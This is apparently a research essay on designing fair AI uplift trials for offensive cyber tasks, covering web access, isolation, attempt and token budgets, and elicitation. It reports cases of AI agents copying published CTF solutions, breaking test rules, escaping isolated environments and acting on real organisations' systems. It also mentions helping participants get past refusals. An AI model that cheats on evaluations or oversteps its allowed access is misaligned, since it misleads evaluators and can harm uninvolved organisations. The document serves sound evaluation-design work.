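Most internet use in agent evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to install software packages. In cyber challenges, agents also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers, which helps with some cryptography problems. After reviewing this use, CAISI decided to allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites in cyber evaluations, and to run coding evaluations offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and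 preventing evaluation cheating*.

CAISI did the review because agents were also finding walkthroughs. It identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge with a solution from the web, and one in which o3 did. No other model it checked had succeeded this way. CAISI counted such cases in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

Other evidence suggests that a leak can matter far more. *CTFusion* reports that adding web search to an agent called D-CIPHER raised its success rate on NYU CTF Bench from 12.59% to 24.07%, but several of the flags came from published solutions. The 11.5-point gain therefore mixes useful research with copying. CAISI's count is a lower bound and covers many older models that had no dedicated search tool, so the two results are compatible. The problem is unlikely to disappear with better models. CyberScoop describes a 2026 AISI study in which models from Anthropic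 and OpenAI broke the rules of CTF tests, including by searching the internet for solutions.

A published solution can distort the comparison between arms even when every arm has the same access. Suppose 10% of the control group, 20% of the chat arm and 40% of the agent arm would solve a challenge without a published solution. A walkthrough then appears online, and 20%, 25% and 50% of these groups, respectively, find it. If finding it is unrelated to whether someone could have solved the challenge anyway, the success rates become 28%, 40% and 70%. The agent arm's lead over the chat arm grows from 20 points to 30, partly because agents search faster. If instead 80% of every group finds the walkthrough, the rates are 82%, 84% and 88%, and the lead shrinks to 4 points.

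New challenges are the best protection, since nobody has published their solutions. In the *CTFusion* tests, agents averaged 14.4% on the established benchmark and 6.3% in live contests. The live challenges may have been harder, but the models could also have seen old solutions during training, and blocking the internet would not remove that advantage. By contrast, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) requires a public write-up for every challenge it selects. This makes partial progress easier to score, but it would be a serious flaw in a trial that allowed web searches.

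If internet access is completely blocked, an agent that knows which program it needs may fail only because it can't download it. A local *mirror*, a copy of a software repository inside the test network, mostly solves this problem. The US research agency IARPA supported studies of human attackers, one of which included a simulated internet segment with a small repository from which participants could install tools (IARPA, 2025). The repository should hold more programs than the challenges require, because otherwise its contents would hint at the solutions.

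"No internet" can also mean different things for people and models. In another study, participants logged in to the test network remotely, for instance from home, and IARPA barred them from bringing their own tools or scripts onto it. Someone at home still has a browser on their own computer. If the agent has no web access and its operator doesn't think to search, the chat arm may have better web access in practice, even though both arms have the same workstation.

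Models retain a great deal of information from the internet. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Sonnet 4.5 recognised a publicised flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking it up. A novice without AI would need a search engine to do that. Blocking the web therefore hurts the control group more than the groups with AI, so the uplift from both chat and agent will look larger than it would among people who can search.

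### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each had to deal with agents that had acted on real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment. Anthropic had stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI had deliberately granted internet access so that agents could download tools, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

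Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. AISI stopped the related evaluations and now requires evaluators to justify internet access in each case. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In some of its runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks such tasks may push models towards solutions that break the rules.

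These incidents don't give a usable rate for planning a trial. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic found real intrusions in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. AISI's tests used difficult tasks and had open internet access by design, and most of the actions came from one model. A trial with a consumer product and its normal filters might have a much lower rate, but rare behaviour could still occur over hundreds of agent sessions.

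The network has to block traffic to everything outside the exercise except the model's provider, because participants can't be the main safeguard. A novice watching an agent may not know that an address belongs to a real company. The chat arm has a person between the model and the network, but someone who runs nearly every suggested command, as Tang and colleagues' contestants did, would stop very little.

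This isolation makes the trial less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Without it, nobody can fetch an unusual program that the mirror lacks, look up a recently published flaw from the workstation or use outside services. Isolation may limit the agent arm more than the chat arm, since an agent can try several downloads in the time a novice needs for one. A result from an isolated trial therefore applies to attackers with a fixed set of tools and may understate agents' advantage outside the laboratory.

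That loss is worth accepting in a trial with novices, because researchers can reduce it with a large mirror and copies of ordinary documentation, but they can't undo an attack on an uninvolved organisation.

### A procedure for matching permissions

The simplest way to match software is to give every participant the same workstation image, a saved copy of a complete machine. In one trial, MITRE (2025) gave human attackers a designated Kali workstation for each challenge and no internet access inside the test environment. A trial with chat and agent arms can do the same and run the agent on the participant's workstation, under an account with the same rights as the participant's. Participants keep a terminal in all arms, so those in the agent arm can take over from the agent at any time. Each challenge should start from a fresh copy of the image.

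Giving all participants the same machine image removes the setup work that real novices would have to do themselves. Sperisen and colleagues think that some non-technical users may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, although chatbots can help with it. Researchers who want to include this barrier can test installation as a separate task.

The team should then complete a table of permissions before recruiting anyone. The version below suits a trial that isolates the effect of letting the model run commands.

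| Permission | Control arm | Chat arm | Agent arm | Check before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on the workstation | Person | Person | Person and model | Run a harmless command from each account |
| Administrator rights | Person | Person | Person and model | Run a command that needs them |
| Preinstalled software | Standard image | Standard image | Standard image | Compare the lists of installed packages |
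| Install more from the mirror | Person | Person | Person and model | Install a package that the image lacks |
| Reach the test network | Person | Person | Person and model | Contact every target |
| Reach the internet from the workstation | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Try several outside addresses |
| Search the web in a separate, logged browser | Person | Person | Person | Search for each challenge's name and text |

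Under these rules, the person can search the web in both AI arms, but the model cannot. A company testing its product as sold would choose differently, because many agents can search the web themselves.

Researchers need to record network permissions for each machine. In Meta's instructions for a 2024 cyber test, the attacking machine and its target can reach each other over a private network, but each has its own setting for internet access. Inspect Cyber, a free package from AISI, can help keep such details consistent. Researchers describe the evaluation in one configuration file and its infrastructure in another, and they can produce several variants of a challenge.

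The checks are needed because a written permission can be wrong, as Anthropic's prompts were. Instructions to participants and models need the same care. CAISI discovered that it had never told models not to look up Cybench solutions online. Every arm should get identical wording for a rule such as "you may read documentation, but not solutions to this challenge".

The pilot that checks for a broken scaffold should run each reference solution under each arm's permissions. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* includes solution variants and recommends an automatic solver that confirms the challenges are solvable. For the chat and control arms, someone should also carry out the solution by hand, because a step that works in a script may require a program the participant can't open. Conversely, the agent may be unable to use a graphical program that a participant can, as the headless sandbox showed. *Do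 Agents Dream of Root Shells?* avoids this problem by including only challenges solvable entirely from the Kali command line, though this leaves out tasks on which people might do better than agents.

The pilot should also include a check for answers that the organisers left behind. CAISI's agents once found a solution in a configuration file, without searching the web. Searching the workstation and the reachable files for each flag takes minutes.

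During the trial, the team needs to log environment failures, such as missing programs, refused permissions, blocked downloads, unreachable targets and hung processes. An error message alone doesn't count as one, because capable agents and people work around many errors. A reasonable test is to repeat the failed step on a fresh copy of the environment with the permissions in the table. If the step works there, the original environment probably caused the failure. If it fails again, the team can use the reference solution to check whether the step was wrong or the setup is broken.

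Logs have to cover both arms equally. Agent software records every command, but a chat page records only what the participant pastes, so the workstation should save all terminal sessions. Otherwise environment failures will seem to occur mostly in the agent arm. Staff should also follow the same rule for helping participants in both arms. For example, they may restart a hung target but not suggest another approach.

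Participants affected by environment failures should stay in the main analysis. Suppose 27 of 45 participants succeed in the agent arm, and 6 of the 18 who fail had a blocked download that should have worked. The success rate is 60%. Removing those six raises it to 69% but breaks the random assignment, because participants who got far enough to need the download may be more skilled than the rest. The team can instead report 60% as the main result and 73% as the rate if all six had succeeded. The true rate in a working environment probably lies between the two.

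## Matching attempts, tokens and time

Even when both arms have the same model and permissions, agent users may get several tries at a challenge in the time chat users need for one. Often nobody plans these extra tries, which come from default settings in the agent software and from how researchers score the runs.

### Where the extra attempts come from

A scaffold may start a new run whenever one ends without a flag. Participants can also restart the agent themselves or run several copies in parallel. Chat users can't easily do the same, because someone has to run the commands for each conversation. Some automatic retries are harmless, such as resending a request after a connection error, which only continues the same attempt.

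Scoring can also add attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on realistic simulated systems, reports Pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. Anthropic ran three trials on each of 18 Firefox vulnerabilities and plotted the shortest time for each vulnerability. By contrast, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and reported the average success rate, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

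Simple arithmetic shows how much this choice can matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.2 of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. An agent arm with five attempts per participant would therefore lead a chat arm with one attempt by 47 percentage points, even if p were the same in both arms. The bias is smaller on very hard and very easy challenges. Going from one attempt to five adds about 4 points when p = 0.01 and 10 points when p = 0.9.

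### Why real attempts depend on each other

Repeated attempts share a model, a challenge and often a person, so they tend to fail for the same reasons. If the workstation lacks a necessary program, all five attempts will probably fail. Two arms with the same average success rate of 20% on the first attempt can therefore have very different success rates after five.

| What produces the 20% average | Success within five attempts |
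|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 20% chance | 67% |
| Attempts have a 40% chance on half of the challenges and no chance on the rest | 46% |
| Attempts always succeed on a fifth of the challenges and never on the rest | 20% |
| The first attempt has a 20% chance and each later one 30%, because earlier attempts helped | 81% |

The case in the last row can occur when an attempt leaves something useful behind, as when one agent in RAND's re-run used another's progress. Sperisen and colleagues warn that incidents that aren't fully resolved could likewise make real systems easier to attack. A participant who has watched one run fail may also give better instructions for the next. In a chat arm, a person's second try is never completely fresh, because they remember the first even when a new conversation clears the model's context.

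*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate was 65.7% with one run and 72.0% with ten. Ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time, so either the short runs rarely succeeded or, more likely, they kept failing on the same tasks. The gain was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where models answer expert questions without tools, from 41.7% to 60.6%.

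With smaller totals, splitting the tokens across several runs lowered performance on TerminalBench, because each run ended before it had made enough progress. Ten runs did better than one only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from the split. McFadyen and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on their hacking tasks, but TerminalBench's command-line tasks resemble hacking more closely than exam questions do. Researchers can't use the formula to convert an agent arm's best-of-five result into a single-attempt result, so they need to record the outcome of the first attempt separately.

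### What more tokens do with the same model

Limits on the length of a run can matter as much as the number of runs. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this with a measure called a *time horizon*. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, fit a curve relating the model's success rate to those times, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A three-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert three hours, however long the model itself runs.

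*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes the Lyptus dataset as 291 tasks with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Some of that increase may come from an extra attempt. According to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus obtained the higher figure by re-running the tasks that the model had failed. This can turn failures into successes but not the reverse, so the score would probably rise even without more tokens. At the original horizon of 3.1 hours, a second independent attempt would lift the success rate from 50% to 75%. If we assume that the odds of success are inversely proportional to task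 length, the second attempt alone would raise the horizon to about 7.5 hours. Real attempts aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller. To isolate the effect of the budget, researchers would have to run every task afresh at 10 million tokens. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, lists single attempts as a limitation of his own earlier measurements, but those measurements don't mix the effect of an extra attempt with that of a larger budget.

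AISI's time horizons are stricter because they require 80% reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the test suite is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That post also says that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

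The raw success rates show the same pattern and don't require such a calculation. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they analysed on AISI's CTF challenges were still improving as they approached that limit.

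Longer attacks need larger budgets. AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with 100 million tokens, Anthropic's model completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A best-of-ten score would have recorded the network as solved. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds that increasing the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The token limit therefore matters in a trial with novices, who could raise it as easily as experts could.

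These totals are so large partly because the scaffold resends the session's history at every step. An agent that takes 500 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens uses 50 million tokens, much of it repeated text. A chat participant who sends 100 messages with an average history of 20,000 tokens uses 2 million. A cap of 2.5 million tokens in both arms would not affect this participant, but it would stop the agent after a twentieth of the tokens it would otherwise use. AISI's low cap makes sense for its goal of comparing models over many months, but in an uplift trial the same cap would mostly reduce the agent's measured advantage.

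Spending limits have a similar effect. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on the Cybench challenges with a limit of $2.10 per run, then calculated how the same runs would have scored with a limit of $0.80. The success rate fell from 86.4% to 76.1%. Both figures come from the same runs, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 achieved most of its successes for less than $0.80, so the lower limit would have reduced its success rate much less.

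### Five ways to equalise the arms

Researchers who want equal budgets have to decide which resource to equalise. Suppose one attempt in the chat arm takes two hours, all of it human work, uses 1 million tokens and costs $1. One attempt in the agent arm takes 30 minutes, including six minutes of human work, uses 8 million tokens and costs $4. Each attempt in either arm has an independent 20% chance of success and ends with one flag submission. Even with the same success rate per attempt, either arm can gain a large lead depending on which resource is limited.

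| Same limit in both arms | Chat attempts | Agent attempts | Chat success | Agent success | Arm it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time: 2 hours | 1 | 4 | 20% | 59% | Agent |
| Human working time: 2 hours | 1 | 20 | 20% | 99% | Agent |
| Tokens: 8 million | 8 | 1 | 83% | 20% | Chat |
| Model charges: $4 | 4 | 1 | 59% | 20% | Chat |
| Flag submissions: 3 | 3 | 3 | 49% | 49% | Neither here |

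Some of these limits would not work as intended. Eight chat attempts would take 16 hours, so participants in an ordinary session would run out of time long before tokens. Twenty agent attempts would take ten hours if run one after another, so a limit on human working time needs a separate limit on session length. An equal token limit would also penalise an agent arm for a wasteful scaffold, since some scaffolds use twice as many tokens per solved task as others.

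The result of matching the arms on money depends on whether the participant's time counts as a cost. If that time is worth $20 an hour, a chat attempt costs $41 and an agent attempt $6. A budget of $41 then buys one chat attempt or six agent attempts, with success rates of 20% and 74%. A criminal group that pays its staff would care about the full cost, but a teenager working in their spare time might care only about the model's charges.

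Flag submissions are a poor measure of effort because many failed attempts never produce a flag to submit. Both arms should still have the same submission limit and receive the same information about whether an answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, average success rose by 10.4 points on TerminalBench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro between the first submission and the last useful one. Telling models whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions raised success by 25.2 points with this information and 9.3 without it. A long random flag is much harder to guess than an exam answer, so the effect in a CTF trial would probably be smaller, unless agents often find decoy flags or submit the right one in the wrong format.

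For most trials with novices, equal clock time is the most practical main limit. Both groups can finish at the same moment, and a real attacker could spend an evening on either system. The gap in RAND's results between eight-hour sessions and agent runs of under an hour shows why researchers should choose the session length deliberately rather than let each system run for as long as it takes. The agent's token or spending limit should also be high enough that few runs reach it.

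AISI credits Irregular with a way of choosing that allowance based on *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the allowance is very low, because almost no attempts succeed, and it rises again when the allowance is very high, because agents spend money on hopeless runs. Cost per success is lowest at an allowance in between, but an attacker may willingly pay more for a better chance, so an uplift trial should set its allowance higher than that.

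Equal clock time doesn't settle whether participants may have more than one run going at once. If the trial compares products as sold, they should be allowed as many parallel runs as the product permits. If it measures the interface effect, one run at a time is better, because otherwise part of the measured effect comes from extra attempts. That limit should also prevent participants from starting the agent on the next challenge while the first run continues.

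### Success as a curve over budget

A single limit still gives a single number, and another limit might have reversed the result. A curve avoids much of this problem. McFadyen and colleagues define it for run i as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where sᵢ is the final score, 1 for a solved challenge and 0 for a failure, and κᵢ is the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The average over all runs gives the share that had succeeded by budget t. In a trial with people, t can be minutes instead of tokens, and everyone assigned to an arm stays in the average, including those who gave up.

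In an invented trial with 45 people per arm, the curves cross.

| Time since the start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat arm | 10% | 22% | 40% | 56% |
| Agent arm | 30% | 36% | 40% | 42% |

The agent arm leads by 20 points with a one-hour deadline, but chat leads by 14 after eight hours. Perhaps agents solve the easy cases quickly and then repeat themselves, while chat users work slowly but learn as they go. The agent adds more risk from attackers with little time, and chat adds more from those who will spend a whole day, so the result isn't a tie even though the curves meet at four hours. Researchers should choose the deadline for the main result before they see the curves, because otherwise they could pick the one that favors the arm they prefer.

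The crossing might also be due to chance. With 45 people in each arm, the 14-point difference after eight hours has a 95% margin of error of about ±20 points, so the data are compatible with the agent arm staying slightly ahead throughout. The curves need confidence intervals, and showing that they really cross requires good evidence of a difference on both sides of the crossing point.

How steeply a curve rises at the end shows whether the limit cut off further successes. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the remaining growth as

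(success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. Applied to hours, the formula gives (42 − 40) / 0.301 ≈ 7 points for the agent arm and (56 − 40) / 0.301 ≈ 53 for the chat arm. Neither curve has levelled off, and the chat arm in particular might have gained a lot from a longer session.

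The choice of horizontal axis also affects how readers interpret the curves. Token curves usually have a logarithmic axis, so a straight line means that each further gain requires more tokens than the last. If success rises by 4 points per doubling, then starting from 10 million tokens, the first 4-point gain takes another 10 million and the next takes another 20 million. Curves may also cross on one axis and not on another. An agent that leads chat at every point on a graph of clock time could trail it at every point on a graph of tokens, so a trial report should include both graphs.

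Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the spending limit, so cutting the runs off earlier in the analysis fairly shows how the agents would have performed under a lower limit. This works less well for people, who usually know how long they have. Someone with eight hours may spend the first one reading documentation that they would skip in a one-hour session. The one-hour point on a curve from people therefore describes the first hour of a long session, and a claim about one-hour sessions needs participants who were given one hour.

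### When a run stops, and who may restart it

A study's stated limit may not be what ends most of its runs. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 30 million tokens per run on SWE-Bench Pro, but they also stopped runs that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models received no feedback on their answers, 92% of runs ended this way and only 8% used up their tokens. *AgentCyberRange* limits web tasks to 150 steps and longer attacks to 500, sets a two-hour timeout, and lets agents stop when they judge the task complete. Reports should therefore give both the limits and the share of runs that ended for each reason.

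A strict stopping rule can also prevent agent users from rephrasing a refused request and carrying on, as chat users can. Kassianik and colleagues ended a run at the first refusal that their software detected. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs and scored 9.4%. Participants in an agent arm need to be able to rephrase and continue too, or the measured interface effect will include the effect of the stopping rule.

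A restart should count as a new attempt only if the model begins with an empty context and the target returns to its original state. If a participant tells a stopped agent to continue, it is still the same attempt. If they clear the agent's context but leave the target as it was, the log should record this separately as a partial restart, because the agent may benefit from earlier progress. The chat arm needs the same categories for new conversations and target resets.

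Participants should restart a hung agent themselves, with the session clock still running, because a real novice would have to notice and deal with the problem. If staff do it for them, the agent arm gets expert help. The training can include a simple rule, such as considering a restart after ten minutes without new output. Automatic restarts should be off unless the product has them by default and the trial is comparing products.

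Staff may step in when the environment fails, for example during an outage at the model's provider. They should then restore the session and give back the lost time, in either arm. McFadyen and colleagues re-ran every run in which a single model response took more than 90 minutes. That is reasonable if the provider caused the delay. But if the model was stuck, a re-run gives it another attempt, so researchers should decide before the trial starts how to distinguish the two cases.

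## Eliciting the model equally well in both arms

Two arms with the same model, permissions and budget can still get different amounts out of the model, because one may have better prompts, better-trained users or fewer refusals. An arm's elicitation gap is how far it falls short of what the model could achieve in that arm. In a trial with people, this can be defined as the success rate the same participants would have reached with the best known prompts, settings and training, minus the rate they actually reached.

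### How unequal gaps distort the comparison

Let C and A be the success rates of the chat and agent arms with the best elicitation. The trial instead measures C − g(chat) and A − g(agent), where g is the gap in each arm. The measured difference is therefore

(A − g(agent)) − (C − g(chat)) = (A − C) + g(chat) − g(agent).

The true difference is A − C, so the bias equals the chat gap minus the agent gap. In the invented cases below, 20% of the control group succeed, and the best-elicited rates are 40% for chat and 60% for the agent. Gaps, differences and uplifts are in percentage points.

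| Case | Chat gap | Agent gap | Chat result | Agent result | Agent minus chat | Chat uplift | Agent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms fully elicited | 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Tuned agent, untrained chat users | 15 | 5 | 25% | 55% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Untuned agent, well-trained chat users | 5 | 25 | 35% | 35% | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Both arms poorly elicited | 15 | 15 | 25% | 45% | 20 | 5 | 25 |

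When researchers tune the agent but don't help chat users, the agent's apparent advantage grows from 20 points to 30, and the uplift from chat shrinks from 20 points to 5. With 45 people per arm, a 5-point uplift has a 95% margin of error of about ±17 points. The researchers would probably report that the chatbot made no significant difference, although it would have doubled the success rate with good elicitation.

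The opposite mistake hides the agent's advantage. A team that trains its chat users thoroughly but installs an unfamiliar agent with poor settings could find no difference between the arms and conclude that letting a model run its own commands adds nothing.

If both gaps are 15 points, they cancel out and the difference between the arms is correct. But both uplifts are too low, and the agent appears to give five times as much uplift as chat when the true ratio is two. Equal elicitation is therefore enough to measure the difference between the arms in percentage points, but measuring uplift over the control group also requires the gaps to be small.

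Researchers can't measure a gap directly, because nobody knows how well a model would perform with untried methods. They can only find a better method, which shows that the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Researchers often write and refine the agent's prompt themselves, as Tang and colleagues did for Claude Code, while chat participants write their own prompts from scratch, often poorly.

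Users' skill with AI can bias the comparison in either direction. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Most participants have probably practiced with chatbots but not agents, which would widen the agent gap. But agents need fewer instructions, so if users prompt poorly, it may affect their results less. Random assignment makes the two arms equally skilled on average, but those skills may still be more useful with one interface than the other.

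Long answers are mainly a problem for chat users. Participants in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* said that OpenAI's o1 often gave too much detail and that sifting through its responses slowed the experiment. Someone directing an agent can skip most of the text because the agent acts on it without them. Asking for shorter answers in the chat system prompt might help, but a team would have to tune the chat arm as well as the agent to find out.

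Refusals can also differ between arms that use the same model. Training gives the model some tendency to refuse in any product, but a provider can add filters to one product and not another, or relax them for approved accounts. A chat product's system prompt has to suit the general public, whereas researchers who use the API can write their own and state that participants have permission to attack the test machines. A coding agent comes with instructions about software work, so a request to repair an attack script may look like ordinary debugging.

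The number of requests also affects how likely a participant is to meet a refusal. A chat participant has to ask for each step of an attack, while an agent user may state the goal once. If each user message has an independent 2% chance of being refused, someone who sends 100 messages has an 87% chance of at least one refusal, and someone who sends five has a 10% chance. A filter that checks every model response would treat the two arms more equally, since an agent's model also responds at every step.

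A refusal also affects the two arms differently. A chat user always sees it, while an agent may skip the refused step and carry on without the participant noticing. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial had a request refused, so researchers can't dismiss these differences as rare.

Unequal reasoning settings are easier to fix but also easy to overlook, because a chat product may automatically set how long the model reasons, while the agent's configuration sets a fixed level. ARC Prize's tests showed that the setting can also matter far more in one scaffold than in another.

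### What the models did alone in a biology trial

The clearest evidence that people can leave much of a model's ability unused comes from biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices computer-based tasks such as troubleshooting virology experiments and writing code for laboratory robots. In one condition, participants could use the web and chat with several leading models from 2025, while in the other they had only the web. Ten participants from non-technical fields alternated between the conditions, and 47 with technical backgrounds each worked in one. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

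AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The trial also tested the models on their own. On most tests for which the paper gives model-only scores, the best model scored higher than the novices using AI. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
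|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (apparently the best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (apparently the best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |

A novice who had copied the best model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored almost twice the average for novices with AI. But participants didn't know which model was best. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that many participants trusted the models too little.

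The gap may have been even larger than these scores suggest, because the models received only a plain prompt without worked examples on the tests in the table, and better prompts might have raised their scores. Some participants also had experience with prompt engineering or evaluating language models, so complete beginners might have benefited less from the models.

The evidence that Humanity's Last Exam is an exception is thin. It contributed only 18 tasks, with one participant per task, and the score of 0.278 matches five correct answers out of 18. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.12 to 0.51, which includes the best model's 0.211. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data for this test early because some participants found its questions posted in full online.

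A long virology task shows how refusals can distort a comparison between people using models and models working alone. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. If two models scored 0.60 and two refused everything, the average would be 0.30, and people who scored 0.50 by rephrasing their requests or switching models would seem to add 0.20. The actual comparison was also uneven because participants received a key scientific paper that the models had to find for themselves, and the participants' instructions left out a section that counted towards the models' grades.

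These gaps may be a different size in hacking. In the biology tests, a person could lower the score by overruling the model's correct answer. Tang and colleagues' contestants ran nearly every command the model suggested, so distrust probably had little effect on their results. Their choice of questions and of which output to paste back would have mattered more. The biology trial also had no agent arm, so it shows that the gap with chat can be large, but we can't tell from it whether that gap is larger than the gap with an agent.

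### What practitioners say about training

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. An appendix summarises interviews with people who have run uplift studies, many of whom had seen participants use AI less than researchers expected. For example, participants in a laboratory may not realise they can upload a photograph of their experiment and ask what went wrong. Some interviewees had seen the opposite problem, where people with AI forgot they could also search the web.

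Most of the interviewees thought participants need AI training, or existing familiarity with the tools, if a study aims to find the most a model can contribute. But training can also teach participants about the task. A lesson on prompting that uses a network scan as its example also teaches them to scan a network. If that knowledge would raise any arm's success rate by 10 percentage points, but only the AI arms attend the lesson, the trial overstates both uplifts by 10 points. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the training to the control group too. The added knowledge doesn't bias the comparison between chat and agent if it helps both arms equally, so their lessons should use the same examples.

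The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described four ways to deal with differences in AI skill: recruit only people with a certain level of skill, randomise separately within each skill level, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Training helps participants get more out of the model. Randomising within skill levels only makes the arms more alike, and adjusting for skill only corrects chance imbalances between them. Recruiting skilled users also reduces differences in skill, but the sample then no longer represents ordinary novices.

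Neither set of interviews measured how much training raises success, and many of the interviewees' studies were in biology. The case for training is based on the interviewees' experience and the gap in the biology trial. A team that wants to know how much an hour of instruction helps people use its own agent will have to test it in a pilot.

Help during the session is also a form of training. In the laboratory study with o1, an expert helped participants who were stuck, for instance by working with them on another prompt without revealing the next step. In a trial with chat and agent arms, a helper who knows chatbots better than agents would improve elicitation more in the chat arm. The laboratory study can't show how much the expert's advice changed its results, because it had only ten participants and both groups could get help.

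### Is poor prompting part of real use?

A reasonable objection to this tuning and training is that real novices write vague prompts, ignore the instructions and give up after a refusal. A trial that trains them out of these habits measures uplift for a kind of attacker who may not exist yet. If the question is how much AI helps untrained novices today, training would bias the estimate upwards.

However, the objection doesn't justify unequal elicitation. If a trial of typical use includes vague questions in the chat arm, it should also include default settings and vague goals in the agent arm, because someone who downloads an agent doesn't have a research team to write its prompt.

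A trial can also make participants prompt worse than they would outside it. Someone who first uses an agent in the morning and has to finish by evening has little time to learn. A real attacker can practise for weeks, read a guide or copy a prompt from someone more skilled, and can choose whichever interface suits them, while a trial assigns one. Untrained participants therefore represent someone's first day with a system better than they represent someone determined to succeed.

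Decisions about releasing a model also depend on how well people will use it after a few years of practice. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say how a model's performance might improve over three to six months as elicitation gets better. For models with downloadable weights, which a developer can't take back, they also ask for an outlook of 12 to 24 months. A trial of typical use can't provide these forecasts, because its estimate becomes outdated as people learn.

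### Estimating typical use and an upper bound

It is better to estimate both typical and upper-bound performance than to use a half-trained group that represents neither. The *typical-use estimate* describes what people achieve with their current systems and habits, and the *upper-bound estimate* describes what they could achieve with good preparation. "Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because somebody may later find a better method, so a report should describe the result as the best performance the researchers obtained.

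| Choice | Typical use | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The introduction that a new user would normally see | Several hours of instruction and practice |
| Prompts | Product defaults, and whatever participants write | Tuned system prompts and templates for participants |
| Reasoning setting | The default in each product | The setting that works best on practice challenges |
| Safeguards | The normal protections for ordinary accounts | Reduced protections, or help with getting past refusals |
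| Help during the session | None, apart from environment failures | A coach who follows the same rules in both arms |

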